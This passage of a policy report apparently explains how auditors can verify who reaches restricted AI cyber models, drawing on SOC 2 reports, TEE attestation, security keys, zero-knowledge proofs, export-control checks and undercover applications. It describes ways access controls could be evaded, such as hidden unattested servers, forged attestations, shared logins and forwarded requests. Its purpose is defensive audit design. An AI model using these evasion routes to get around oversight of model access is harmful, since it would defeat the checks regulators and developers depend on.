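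A report's scope can be specific. For the report of CDCK (2026), which makes the Discourse forum software, accountants examined one system, the company's hosted forum service, against the security criteria for the period from June 2025 to May 2026. If CDCK had a team of penetration testers with their own laptops, a reader would have to check the system description to find out whether it included them.

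The period a report covers can also be short. The travel company ATPI (2025) has a Type 2 report that covers only three months, from December 2024 to February 2025. A red team could apply in October with a genuine report whose testing ended in February.

A Type I report is even narrower. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the design of controls on one software platform on 1 August 2025. Because it covers a single day, it could not have ruled out METR's accidental exposure of an endpoint the following May.

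Even a clean Type II report on the right system may leave the access list untested. Suppose a developer's report includes the control "managers approve all access to production systems", and the accountants test 25 staff accounts and find an approval for each. That tests only employees' access to servers. The six unapproved credentials in the earlier example belonged to customers, a demonstration and an unknown person, so none would have been in the sample. The auditor should therefore look up the control in the report and check which accounts the accountants sampled from. The auditor should also read any exceptions listed, because a few exceptions needn't prevent a favourable opinion.

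A developer could fix this by putting the access list into the system description and asking the accountants to test the four claims. Newer certificates need the same scrutiny. In October, the American accountants' association (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a certification for the business risks of AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. A developer could manage those risks well and still have an active account for someone who should not have access.

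### How a chip can attest to software

Hardware attestation lets an outsider check which software is running on a remote computer. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the computer whose encrypted memory even the owner is not supposed to be able to read or change.

In this invented example, a developer puts a small program, a gateway, in front of its restricted model. The gateway checks the key that comes with each request against the access list. If the key is on the list, it passes the request to the model. Attestation would then work like this:

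1. **Publish.** The developer gives the auditor the gateway's source code and the instructions for building it. The auditor reads the code, builds the program and calculates its hash.
2. **Measure.** When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it is about to run. This hash is called the measurement.
3. **Sign.** The gateway creates a public key and a private key, and the private one never leaves the TEE. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement, the public key, a hash of the access list and a random number that the auditor has just sent. The random number prevents someone from replaying an old statement. The signing key is built into the chip, and nobody is supposed to be able to extract it.
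4. **Compare.** The auditor checks the signature with the chip manufacturer's public key. The measurement has to match the auditor's own build, and the list's hash has to match the list that the auditor examined.
5. **Release.** If everything matches, whoever holds the password to the model servers encrypts it with the gateway's public key and sends it. Only that gateway can decrypt it.

If an engineer added a line of code to let a friend through, the measurement would change and the gateway wouldn't receive the password. The same method could protect the logs. If the published code doesn't answer a request until the log returns a receipt, the auditor knows that nobody has removed this rule from that server.

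The release step depends on who holds the password. If the developer's engineers have it too, they can give it to any program. A separate team or the auditor could hold it instead. If the auditor holds it, though, a fault on the auditor's side might cut off every customer.

A valid statement proves that the published code started on a genuine chip with a particular list, but not that the list is right. If the developer in the earlier example had put Harbour Rail Ltd's key on the list by mistake, the gateway would have admitted the wrong company and the attestation would still have been valid.

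Attestation also doesn't prove that no other copy of the model is running. A developer with 40 model servers could put 39 of them behind attested gateways and leave the last one open to a favoured customer. The auditor would receive 39 valid statements and could discover the other server only through the inventory of routes or the hardware totals. Attestation is therefore much more useful when the auditor knows how many statements to expect.

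The auditor also needs to know which machine sent the statement. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) summarised research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a compromised one, because the protocol checks the software but not the server's location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the statement to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. An auditor can reduce the problem by visiting the data centre and matching statements to physical machines.

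A valid signature can come from a chip with a known fault. AMD fixed a fault in its server processors in late 2025, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum firmware version that an attestation should show for each product. The auditor should reject statements from older versions even when the signature and measurement are correct.

### The cost of attested audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to let an auditor test a model when the auditor and developer don't trust each other. The developer sends its encrypted model to the TEE, and the auditor sends its encrypted test questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes only the result and a signed statement that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train the model on the questions.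 Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that took the test.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

| Setup | Speed in tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with the enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor without it | 2.04 | $2.61 |
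| Graphics chip without it | 202 | $0.12 |

The attested version cost about 48 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from using an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the ratio to fall to about five on graphics chips that support trusted execution environments (TEEs).

The hypothetical gateway would avoid most of this overhead because it only checks keys, which takes little computing. The model would run on ordinary servers outside the TEE, so the auditor would still have to make sure nobody could reach those servers without going through a gateway.

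The same design could compare two secret lists. A government and a developer would each send an encrypted list to a TEE running code that both had read, and the TEE would release only the matches. Unlike private set intersection, this code could match two spellings of the same company's name. But both sides would have to trust the chip, and a government might not want to trust one with a classified list after the 2025 attacks on these chips.

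### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' replies

That October, researchers published three attacks, Wiretap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors. All three require physical access to the server. TEE.fail works on recent machines, and SecurityWeek quotes its discoverers as saying it also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips, which many AI models run on.

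AMD and Intel both replied that their products were never meant to withstand this kind of attack. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigations, and Intel's statement, *TEE.fail* (2025), did not change its earlier position. AMD did release fixes for a different physical attack, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, while maintaining that the attack was outside the product's promised protections. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence that criminals had used the TEE.fail attack.

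In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier criticized the manufacturers' argument, pointing out that these enclaves are supposed to protect against attackers with physical access.

The problem has continued into 2026. In September, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported that someone with control of a server and brief physical access could make an untrusted machine pass as a trusted one. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that another attack, Mior, let attackers forge attestation reports on AMD hardware.

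Many cloud customers can accept the manufacturers' position because the cloud company's guards keep strangers away from the servers. That is much less reassuring in an access audit, because the guards work for the developer or its cloud provider, and the auditor is checking the same people who could most easily carry out a physical attack.

Still, a developer could give a customer secret access without tampering with a chip, by running another copy of the model on a server the auditor didn't know about. The physical attacks matter most when a regulator relies on attestation from every server to show that no such copy exists. In that case the regulator should have an independent company house the servers, or inspect them without notice.

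### Security keys that attest to their type

A security key is a small device that a person plugs into a computer or holds against a phone to sign in. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to register at least one that meets FIDO2, a standard for signing in with cryptographic keys.

During registration, the device creates a new private key, which stays inside it. It sends OpenAI the matching public key and signed information about its model. OpenAI checks that information and rejects some models, currently including the TrustKey T110 and T120. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify either, because it could be copied to another device.

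This protects well against a thief in another country, who can't copy the private key by infecting the user's laptop. But the signed information identifies the type of device, not the person holding it. If an approved researcher lends her key and its PIN to her brother, OpenAI still receives a valid signature.

A user may not sign in with her registered key. OpenAI's security settings require two ways to sign in, and the second can be an ordinary passkey. An auditor should find out whether Daybreak accepts sessions that began with the second method, and count those sessions. Members of approved organisations follow a separate process, so the auditor can't assume that they have hardware keys.

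OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval if the account no longer has a qualifying key, and the person then has to verify their identity again. The auditor can test this by removing the only qualifying key from an approved test account and trying to use Daybreak.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved. The developer first commits to the data by producing a short fingerprint of it, such as a Merkle root. It then answers random mathematical challenges about the calculation, and if it had cheated at any step, it would almost certainly get one wrong. Anyone can check the proof without having to trust a chip manufacturer.

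Most of the research concerns proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. Producing these proofs has been slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with seven billion parameters and found that one proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. The paper's own method needs only milliseconds, but it replaces the cryptographic guarantee with an assumption about how easily different computations can be told apart. *NanoZK* (2026) ruled out using its proofs in live conversation and recommended them for uses such as sampled audits.

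Proofs are getting faster to generate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system from the company Attestable that proves 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip. The same paper lists zkLLM at just under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens on a model less than half that size. The two tests used different chips and settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is very large. Even at 15 minutes per request, a developer could prove 20 randomly chosen requests a day with five hours of computing.

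Xia and colleagues describe an attack on these proofs in which a provider keeps a large model's structure but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof is still valid. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves claims about the outcome of a model's training, without revealing its weights or training data. Neither kind of proof identifies the person who received an answer, which an access audit needs to establish.

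A proof about the access list would be more relevant and would probably take much less computation, since it would cover 1,200 credentials instead of billions of weights. The developer could commit to its approvals and its live credentials, then prove that every credential belongs to an approved party. As with private set intersection, though, an auditor would first have to check that both lists were complete, and would usually have seen the names by then. The proof would mainly benefit outsiders, such as a foreign government that wanted to confirm the comparison every day without learning who the customers were.

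### Ranking the evidence

The table starts with the evidence that requires the most trust in the parties under audit. The order is approximate because each kind of evidence supports a different claim.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's signed statement | The customer took responsibility for a control | The customer's honesty, and the signer's knowledge of what staff actually do |
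| Token from the customer's identity system | A program that the customer authorised sent the request | The customer's administrators |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Controls on a named system worked during a stated period | The managers' description of the system, and the accounting firm's tests |
| Attested security key | Someone registered a device of an accepted type | The device's manufacturer, and the owner not to lend it |
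| Hardware attestation from the developer's own data centre | Published code started with a particular list | The chip and its firmware, and everyone who can touch the server |
| Hardware attestation from an independent data centre | The same | The chip and its firmware, and the data centre's staff |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A calculation on committed data was correct | The cryptography and the proof software, and whoever checked that the data was complete |
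| Auditor's own test of the live system | What the system did that day | The auditor's own work, and that nobody gave the test special treatment |

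## Check who uses the capability and for what

A genuine customer with a valid approval and the right security key can still misuse its access. It might let another company use its account, or test a system whose owner never agreed to the test. To detect this, an auditor has to examine what the customer does after approval. Export officials have long done similar work with physical goods.

### How export officials check a delivery

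BIS, the US export-control agency, makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, an official checks that the buyer is genuine before anything ships. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as declared.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the process. A specialist picks a risky shipment from trade records, licences and intelligence reports, and tries to get the invoice and shipping papers from the exporter. An export control officer, usually based at a US embassy, then goes to the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence such as photographs. Finally, a supervisor gives the check one of three ratings:

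- **Favourable:** the buyer is using the goods as the rules allow, and BIS does nothing more.
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of misuse or diversion. BIS should put the buyer on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead.
- **Unverified:** the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused or had no office at its address. BIS should put the buyer on the watch list and may also nominate it for the public Unverified List.

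The Unverified List lets officials act without proof of wrongdoing. Under eCFR's *§ 744.15 Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, BIS can list a foreign company if it can't show what happened to the goods, if officials can't locate it, or if its government prevents them from visiting. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions to supply the company. Even for goods that need no licence, the company must first sign a statement naming the final user and agreeing to checks on its transactions from the past five years. It can get off the list by passing a check.

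If a check hasn't taken place within 60 days of BIS requesting it, BIS can add the company to its Unverified List, according to FinIntegrity's *Unverified and Unsure* (2024). If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the stricter Entity List. A foreign government's persistent refusal to allow checks can also lead to this move, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

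Buyers that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already trusts can apply to its Validated End-User (VEU) programme, which lets them receive eligible goods without a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires them to sign a statement allowing on-site reviews by US officials. They must also promptly report any material change to what they told BIS.

The data-centre version of the programme is the closest existing model for access to AI. Under the October 2024 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the operator reports twice a year on its stock of controlled goods, how it uses its computing power, who its customers are, and what they use that power for. BIS can revoke VEU status, and in September 2025 it published a rule revoking the authorisations in China.

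### How well the checks have worked

In the 2025 fiscal year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks. Export control officers posted abroad did about 88% of all the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025), an average of roughly 135 checks each. By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65 because its resources were "spread too thin", its head told Congress (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

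The inspector general's audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus covered 676 visits in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The auditors read 157 files and found that 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's system. Staff later produced documents for 79 of these, but they couldn't find even the officer's report for seven.

Staff also failed to act on some bad results. In one case a company ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. None of the 29 unverified checks from fiscal year 2022 led to a listing.

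The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found similar problems with China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports for a post-shipment check, or about one in 10,000. The total seems to include ordinary goods, so BIS probably selected a higher share of the sensitive ones. Of the 642 checks BIS approved over five years, 99 were still open, and officials had never carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned this from the auditors. BIS replied that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement and disputed the finding that its action was inadequate, but it accepted both recommendations.

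Visits in China need the Chinese government's approval and must take place within 180 days of shipment, whereas officers elsewhere can often visit up to five years after shipment, according to a House committee report summarised in *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* (2024). A dishonest buyer could keep a machine in place for six months and then move it with little fear of a visit.

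BIS's licensing decisions looked much better than its follow-up. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) examined 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS had approved for exports to China over five years and found none that broke the rules. An AI developer could likewise approve access carefully but neglect to check how it is used.

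A developer can easily avoid some of BIS's mistakes. BIS specialists chose shipments by different methods, with one searching the past 12 months and another the past five years. A developer should use one written method to choose which customers to review, and add a few at random so that no customer can be sure of avoiding review. Its system should also alert a manager when a review is overdue, which BIS's system can't do.

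### Diversion after a clean sale

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. If the charges are true, checking the first buyer's location would not have revealed the breach, because it happened later, when someone sent the servers on to China.

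Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, wrote that Justice Department actions had revealed the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips into China, often through shell companies. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes smugglers who falsified the certificates that name the final user, and warns that these smugglers can pass audits. An auditor who reads only the buyer's documents could approve a diverted shipment.

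### What carries over to a model on a network

An access auditor has no serial number to look for on a shelf, because the model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud provider runs. This makes some parts of the check easier and others harder:

| | Server sold abroad | Model used over a network |
|---|---|---|
| What to verify | The machine is at the declared site and in declared use | Approved people are using the model for approved work |
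| Evidence of use | Perhaps one visit | A record of every request, if logging is complete |
| Who can obstruct | The buyer or its government | The customer, for any evidence it holds |
| Method of diversion | Shipping the machine to someone else | Sharing a login or forwarding someone else's requests |
| Remedy | Penalties and a ban on future sales, since the machine is already gone | Ending access within minutes |

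The developer can close a customer's account to stop further use, but it can't recall output the customer has already saved, such as a working exploit.

Access is also much easier to divert than a server. Suppose an approved security firm in Singapore writes a small program that forwards an unapproved company's requests under the firm's credentials. No goods cross a border, and the developer sees a valid login from the firm's usual network address.

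The firm's records may still reveal the arrangement. Ten testers might appear to be working on hundreds of unrelated systems, or the traffic might follow the working day of another country. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a busy testing firm has many clients and AI agents can run all night, but both are good reasons to choose that firm for a review.

### Employees' nationality

The June 2026 letters restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't verify quickly. Deemed-export rules create the same difficulty for any employer with controlled technology. The rules treat a release to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian.

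An employer may not know the nationality of its staff. In the United States, a driving licence and a social security card are enough to prove the right to work, but neither proves citizenship. Anti-discrimination law also limits which documents an employer can demand when hiring. The employer should therefore check nationality separately, and only for staff whose work requires access.

BIS relies partly on companies to do these checks properly. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found in 2024 that BIS had no programme for assessing whether companies' internal controls worked. BIS agreed to reduce the risk and planned more outreach to companies, which would not test whether their controls work.

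An auditor can test an access restriction based on people's status by comparing the list of people with access against the employer's record of each person's status. The record includes which document the employer saw and the date, which matters because a person's status can change. The auditor can inspect a sample of the original documents at the employer's office, so the developer never has to collect passports from its customers' staff.

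Regulators can also write rules that are easier to check. The second June letter exempted the foreign employees of listed institutions, so an auditor examining those institutions' use of Mythos 5 then had to verify only that each user was an employee, which payroll records can show.

### Turning the customer's terms into tests

OpenAI's participant addendum, as published in August 2026 under the programme's old name, contains several limits that an auditor can use as criteria:

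| The customer agrees to | Evidence | Question to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work | Sampled sessions and written permission for each system | May the customer keep an exploit after the test? |
| Give access only to its own personnel with a valid need | User list compared with staff records | Do contractors count as personnel? |
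| Not share or sell access without OpenAI's written consent | Contracts, invoices and programs that hold keys | May a client receive the model's raw output? |
| Report material changes to its application | Application compared with the current owners, staff and purpose | Which changes are material? |
| Report suspected unauthorised use immediately | Customer's incident records compared with the notices OpenAI received | How many hours does "immediately" allow? |

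Approved government users have narrower terms. They can use the models only for an approved government mission, environment or protected infrastructure, and a contractor can't use this access for its commercial clients. If a contractor does both government and commercial work, the auditor should check that the commercial team has no access.

The addendum gives neither OpenAI nor any outsider an express right to inspect the customer. OpenAI can require "additional documentation or assurances", impose new conditions or suspend access, so it could tell a customer to accept a review or lose the models. This would probably work if the customer wants to keep its access, but not if it has something to hide and is willing to leave. A regulator that wanted an inspection would have to persuade OpenAI to demand it.

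A better approach would be to get consent in advance, as the VEU programme does. When applying for access, the customer could agree to let a named auditor see its user list, permissions and stored sessions at five days' notice. This duty should continue for a year after access ends, so that the customer can't avoid a review by closing its account.

Anthropic's public guide doesn't mention inspections of customers either, but it sets clearer limits on client work. Ordinary approval covers security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent bug-bounty research. A firm that serves clients needs separate approval for each service, even if it has a client's written permission. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for serving customers without this approval. If a company relies on outside testers, Anthropic expects the testing firm to apply.

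OpenAI's rules on client work are harder to apply. OpenAI allows customers to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but says Daybreak is for internal use and not for a customer's own customers. A penetration tester working on a client's server seems to meet the first rule but may break the second. The auditor should get OpenAI's interpretation in writing before reviewing a testing firm.

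### A review of one approved organisation

In this invented example, Tarn Valley Water has Red Team Access from Anthropic for a 14-person team that tests the utility's own systems. An auditor could review it in five steps:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The auditor gets the application, the conditions of approval and six months of access records from the developer. She then has whoever stores the prompts and outputs preserve them, because the developer's normal practice is to delete them after 30 days.
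2. **Compare users with staff records.** The auditor gets the staff list from the personnel department, since the red team's manager might leave out an awkward name. The workspace has 16 users, of whom 14 are on the team. One of the others moved to the finance department in September, and the last is a contractor employed by a testing firm.
3. **Check permission for every system tested.** A computer extracts the network addresses and domain names from the preserved sessions and finds 212 systems. The utility owns 211 of them, and the last belongs to its billing supplier. The supplier confirms by telephone that it gave permission, but the document is dated two days after the test. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance.
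4. **Compare sessions with the declared purpose.** The auditor chooses 60 sessions at random and adds the ten that look strangest. For each one, she looks for a test plan or work order from before the session, and asks the user what it was for. She can explain 69 of them. The other has no paperwork, and the employee who ran it has left.
5. **Trace the recipients.** The auditor asks who received reports, code and raw output, then checks the answers against emails and contracts. She also looks for programs that forward requests from outside. The team had given an exploit to a neighbouring utility with the same pumps, to help it test its own repair. This may have been sensible, but the approval didn't clearly allow it.

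The auditor should rate each finding separately. The cases of the former team member, the contractor and the late permission are breaches, although nobody seems to have meant any harm. The unexplained session is unverified. The developer has to decide whether the approval allowed the team to share the exploit, and should write down the answer for other customers.

An unverified result needs a deadline for resolving it, as under the export rules. The developer might give Tarn Valley 30 days to find the missing work order or contact the former employee, then suspend the team's access if the utility makes no serious effort. If the utility tries but can do neither, the result stays unverified, and the auditor can examine more of the team's sessions at the next review.

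### Where confidentiality stops the review

Some of the evidence will contain secrets that the auditor doesn't need. To establish that a test was authorised, she needs the system's address, the owner's permission and the dates, but not the details of an unfixed flaw. She can read sessions on the customer's premises and take away only her conclusions. She also needs names, teams and employment dates from the personnel department, but not pay or medical records.

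Testing firms have a harder problem, because they often promise not to reveal who their clients are. A firm could show the auditor a contract with the client's name removed, but she couldn't confirm that the client was real or owned the system. A better option is for the firm to ask the client to confirm directly to the auditor that it permitted the testing. If the client refuses, the auditor should rate that work as unverified, even if the firm has a good reputation.

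For classified government work, only a reviewer with the right clearance can read the sessions. An auditor without that clearance may still be able to compare the number of users with the approved limit, but she should say that she didn't examine what they did.

If a customer that stores its own prompts and outputs refuses to show them, the developer can end its access, but only a government with legal authority can force the customer to produce records. Auditors should therefore report how many organisations and sessions they couldn't verify, and not count them as passing.

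## Test the controls with undercover applications

An approval file can look perfect even if the applicant is an impostor. An auditor who rereads the file sees the same documents as the reviewer, so a forgery that fooled the reviewer may also fool the auditor. If every approved party is genuine, the reviewers may be good at catching impostors, or no impostor may have applied yet.

In an undercover test, the auditor sends in applicants it knows to be unqualified and counts how many get approved. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the US government to test DNA suppliers this way. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) criticises the earlier reliance on suppliers' own statements of compliance and proposes stress tests of how they screen both orders and customers.

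### Three rounds with radioactive materials

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most states license the companies that use radioactive materials, for example to treat cancer. Terrorists could put some of these materials in a dirty bomb, which spreads them with ordinary explosives. GAO, Congress's audit agency, has run three rounds of tests on the licensing system using fake companies.

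In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office obtained a real licence for radioactive materials within 28 days for a company that didn't exist. Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't interview the applicant in person or visit the company, according to Digges (2007). The investigators then altered the licence and used it to persuade sellers to agree to supply a dangerous quantity of radioactive material.

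The NRC responded with new guidance and a checklist, and told officials to visit every unknown applicant before issuing a licence. GAO's *Nuclear Security*, published in 2016, tested this change. GAO set up three companies and leased an empty space for each, without trying to make it look like a working business. In two cases the official who visited asked enough questions to stop the application. In the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances, and GAO got a licence and more commitments from sellers, a failure that a review of the checklist could easily have missed.

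The third round, reported in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), tested the sellers. Investigators used shell companies and forged licences to buy material from two vendors, then refused the deliveries so that the material went back safely. According to the NRC, GAO had started setting up five shell companies in 2020, and NRC staff learned of the investigation in March 2022.

The NRC responded to the second round by retraining officials, but was much slower to act on GAO's 2016 recommendation that sellers should have to check these licences with the regulator. NRC staff advised against the change in 2017, and a draft rule failed in March 2024 because the commissioners couldn't reach a decision. They had taken no further action by March 2026.

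An AI access programme could have the same weakness wherever one company relies on another's approval. For example, an undercover customer who hasn't enrolled with OpenAI could ask Amazon for OpenAI's cyber models on Bedrock, to find out whether Amazon checks for enrolment.

### Purchases that broke no rule

An undercover buyer can succeed even when every seller follows the rules. For GAO's *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009), investigators used invented identities, a front company and American mailboxes to buy 12 types of sensitive equipment. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls* reports that seven of the 12 had already appeared in criminal cases about illegal exports. According to SatNews (2009), GAO also worked with foreign law-enforcement officials to test whether it could send dummy items abroad undetected.

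Nextgov's *Sensitive military technology easily bought and sent to foreign countries* (2009) reports that the sellers only asked the buyers to sign forms promising not to use the equipment illegally. The law restricted exports but put few limits on sales inside the United States, so the sellers had no duty to check a domestic buyer. GAO suggested that restricting domestic sales could be key to preventing illegal exports. There is little public evidence of what changed afterwards.

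In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) found a similar gap among companies that make DNA to order. They ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and some orders also included fragments for the toxin ricin. The customer used a pseudonym and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory work. The fragments were legal to buy, and Esvelt (2024) reports in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that the FBI had approved the test.

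Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped DNA. Only one of them asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. It asked because it had detected ricin, and it shipped the influenza fragments without comment.

Several suppliers later said they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because each fragment was legal and because asking customers for proof would send them to less careful competitors. The test therefore didn't distinguish suppliers that had missed the sequences from those that had noticed them and shipped anyway. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), apparently referring to this test, calls the test's methodology "hotly debated" but adds that several unpublished studies support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate.

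The immediate response was weak. Several weeks after law enforcement was supposed to have contacted the suppliers, the team placed undisguised orders with eight American firms that don't belong to the industry's screening consortium. All eight shipped the orders without checking the customer's identity.

A legal requirement seems to work better. Edison and colleagues report that suppliers serving French researchers adopted more screening tools after France publicised its rules on DNA fragments in 2024. A US Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill would also provide for undercover-style tests at random intervals.

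Before testing an AI developer, the regulator should decide whether each fictitious application will test the reviewers or the criteria. If an applicant meets every published criterion but still shouldn't have access, the criteria are at fault for an approval, not the reviewer.

### Why the test needs honest applicants

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested firms that set up companies for customers. International rules call for these firms, like banks, to verify who their customers are. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what identity documents each firm required. Of the replies, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none.

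The researchers assigned different kinds of customer to the firms at random. Some emails came from a low-risk consultant in a country such as Norway, and others from someone with obvious signs of corruption or terrorist financing. These are the results for the international sample, as shares of all emails sent:

| Customer | Offered a company without any ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 8.7% | 44.9% |
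| Signs of corruption | 8.9% | 53.6% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 5.4% | 58.1% |

The firms were about as willing to provide an anonymous company to an apparently corrupt customer as to a harmless one. Without the low-risk emails, the researchers could have mistaken the high rate of silence for caution. To check whether silence meant caution, they sent the firms that had never replied a harmless question, asking if they were still in business, and about nine in ten ignored that too.

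*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared these results with a second round in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their rules. This time 10% of emails led to an offer without any ID, up from 8.7%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the increase may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement. One popular reform had been to create public registers of company owners, but these accepted entries without proof, and the British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

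An access audit needs honest applicants for the same reason. If a developer refuses all ten impostors, it may be checking carefully, or it may be refusing almost everyone.

### How to run a test lawfully

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of an AI access programme. The closest model may be EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, a plan to test DNA suppliers using customers and orders with different levels of risk. Its designers intended to consult suppliers and law enforcement before starting.

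An undercover test first needs written authority. A private auditor who invents a company and submits forged documents could be committing fraud. Findley's team avoided legal trouble by asking for offers without buying anything or signing documents in false names. That would be difficult here because Anthropic's application includes an identity check and signed statements about security. The regulator should therefore have a lawyer confirm that a statute allows the test. It should also set out in writing who may take part, which false statements they may make and when the test ends.

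The developer can consent to being deceived, but not on behalf of others, such as Persona or the organisations that issue testers' certificates. Investigators can avoid some of this problem by applying under their own names, with their own passports, on behalf of an invented company. For Anthropic's Specialized Access, someone on the government side of the review also needs to know about the test.

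Two or three people at the developer should know about the test, perhaps the chief lawyer and a senior security engineer. They shouldn't review applications or manage those who do. They need a sealed list of the fictitious applicants so that they can step in if a reviewer reports one to the police, which would be a good result for the developer but a waste of police time. A government that suspects the developer of cheating might tell nobody there, provided it has the legal power to test the developer without its knowledge and another way to stop the test safely.

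The applicants should vary in plausibility:

| Applicant | What the auditor knows | What a wrong decision would show |
|---|---|---|
| Crude impostor | A required document is missing | The reviewer didn't check that the file was complete |
| Ordinary impostor | The file is complete, but the named client has never heard of the firm | The reviewer didn't contact the client |
| Careful impostor | The documents hold up, but a prohibited owner controls the firm | The ownership check is weak or missing |
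| Honest applicant | The firm meets every criterion | The reviewer wrongly refused a qualified party |

Each impostor should have only one fault, so that an approval shows which check failed.

The honest applicants can be real firms that already planned to apply. The auditor checks their evidence before they apply for the same tier and in the same weeks as the impostors. The auditor should spread all the applications across reviewers and avoid reusing wording that could give the test away.

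Anthropic requires small testing firms to have been registered for a year, so the regulator would have to register some of its invented companies more than a year ahead. It should also keep the number of applications small, because each fake application makes real applicants wait longer.

The test should stop at approval, before anyone uses the restricted capability, much as GAO refused its deliveries. In Claude Console, the investigator can leave the grant unassigned. On a Team plan, where access is automatic, the security engineer who knows about the test should block the restricted setting on the account in advance. Afterwards, the developer cancels the approvals and the auditor confirms that no invented company is still on the access list.

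### Requests that should fail

Undercover applications test the decision to approve a party. The auditor should also test whether the system blocks unauthorized requests. These could come from an ordinary public account, an account whose approval has ended, someone using an expired key, or a user at an approved company who isn't in the right workspace. The auditor sends a request for each case through every plausible route, and every request should fail.

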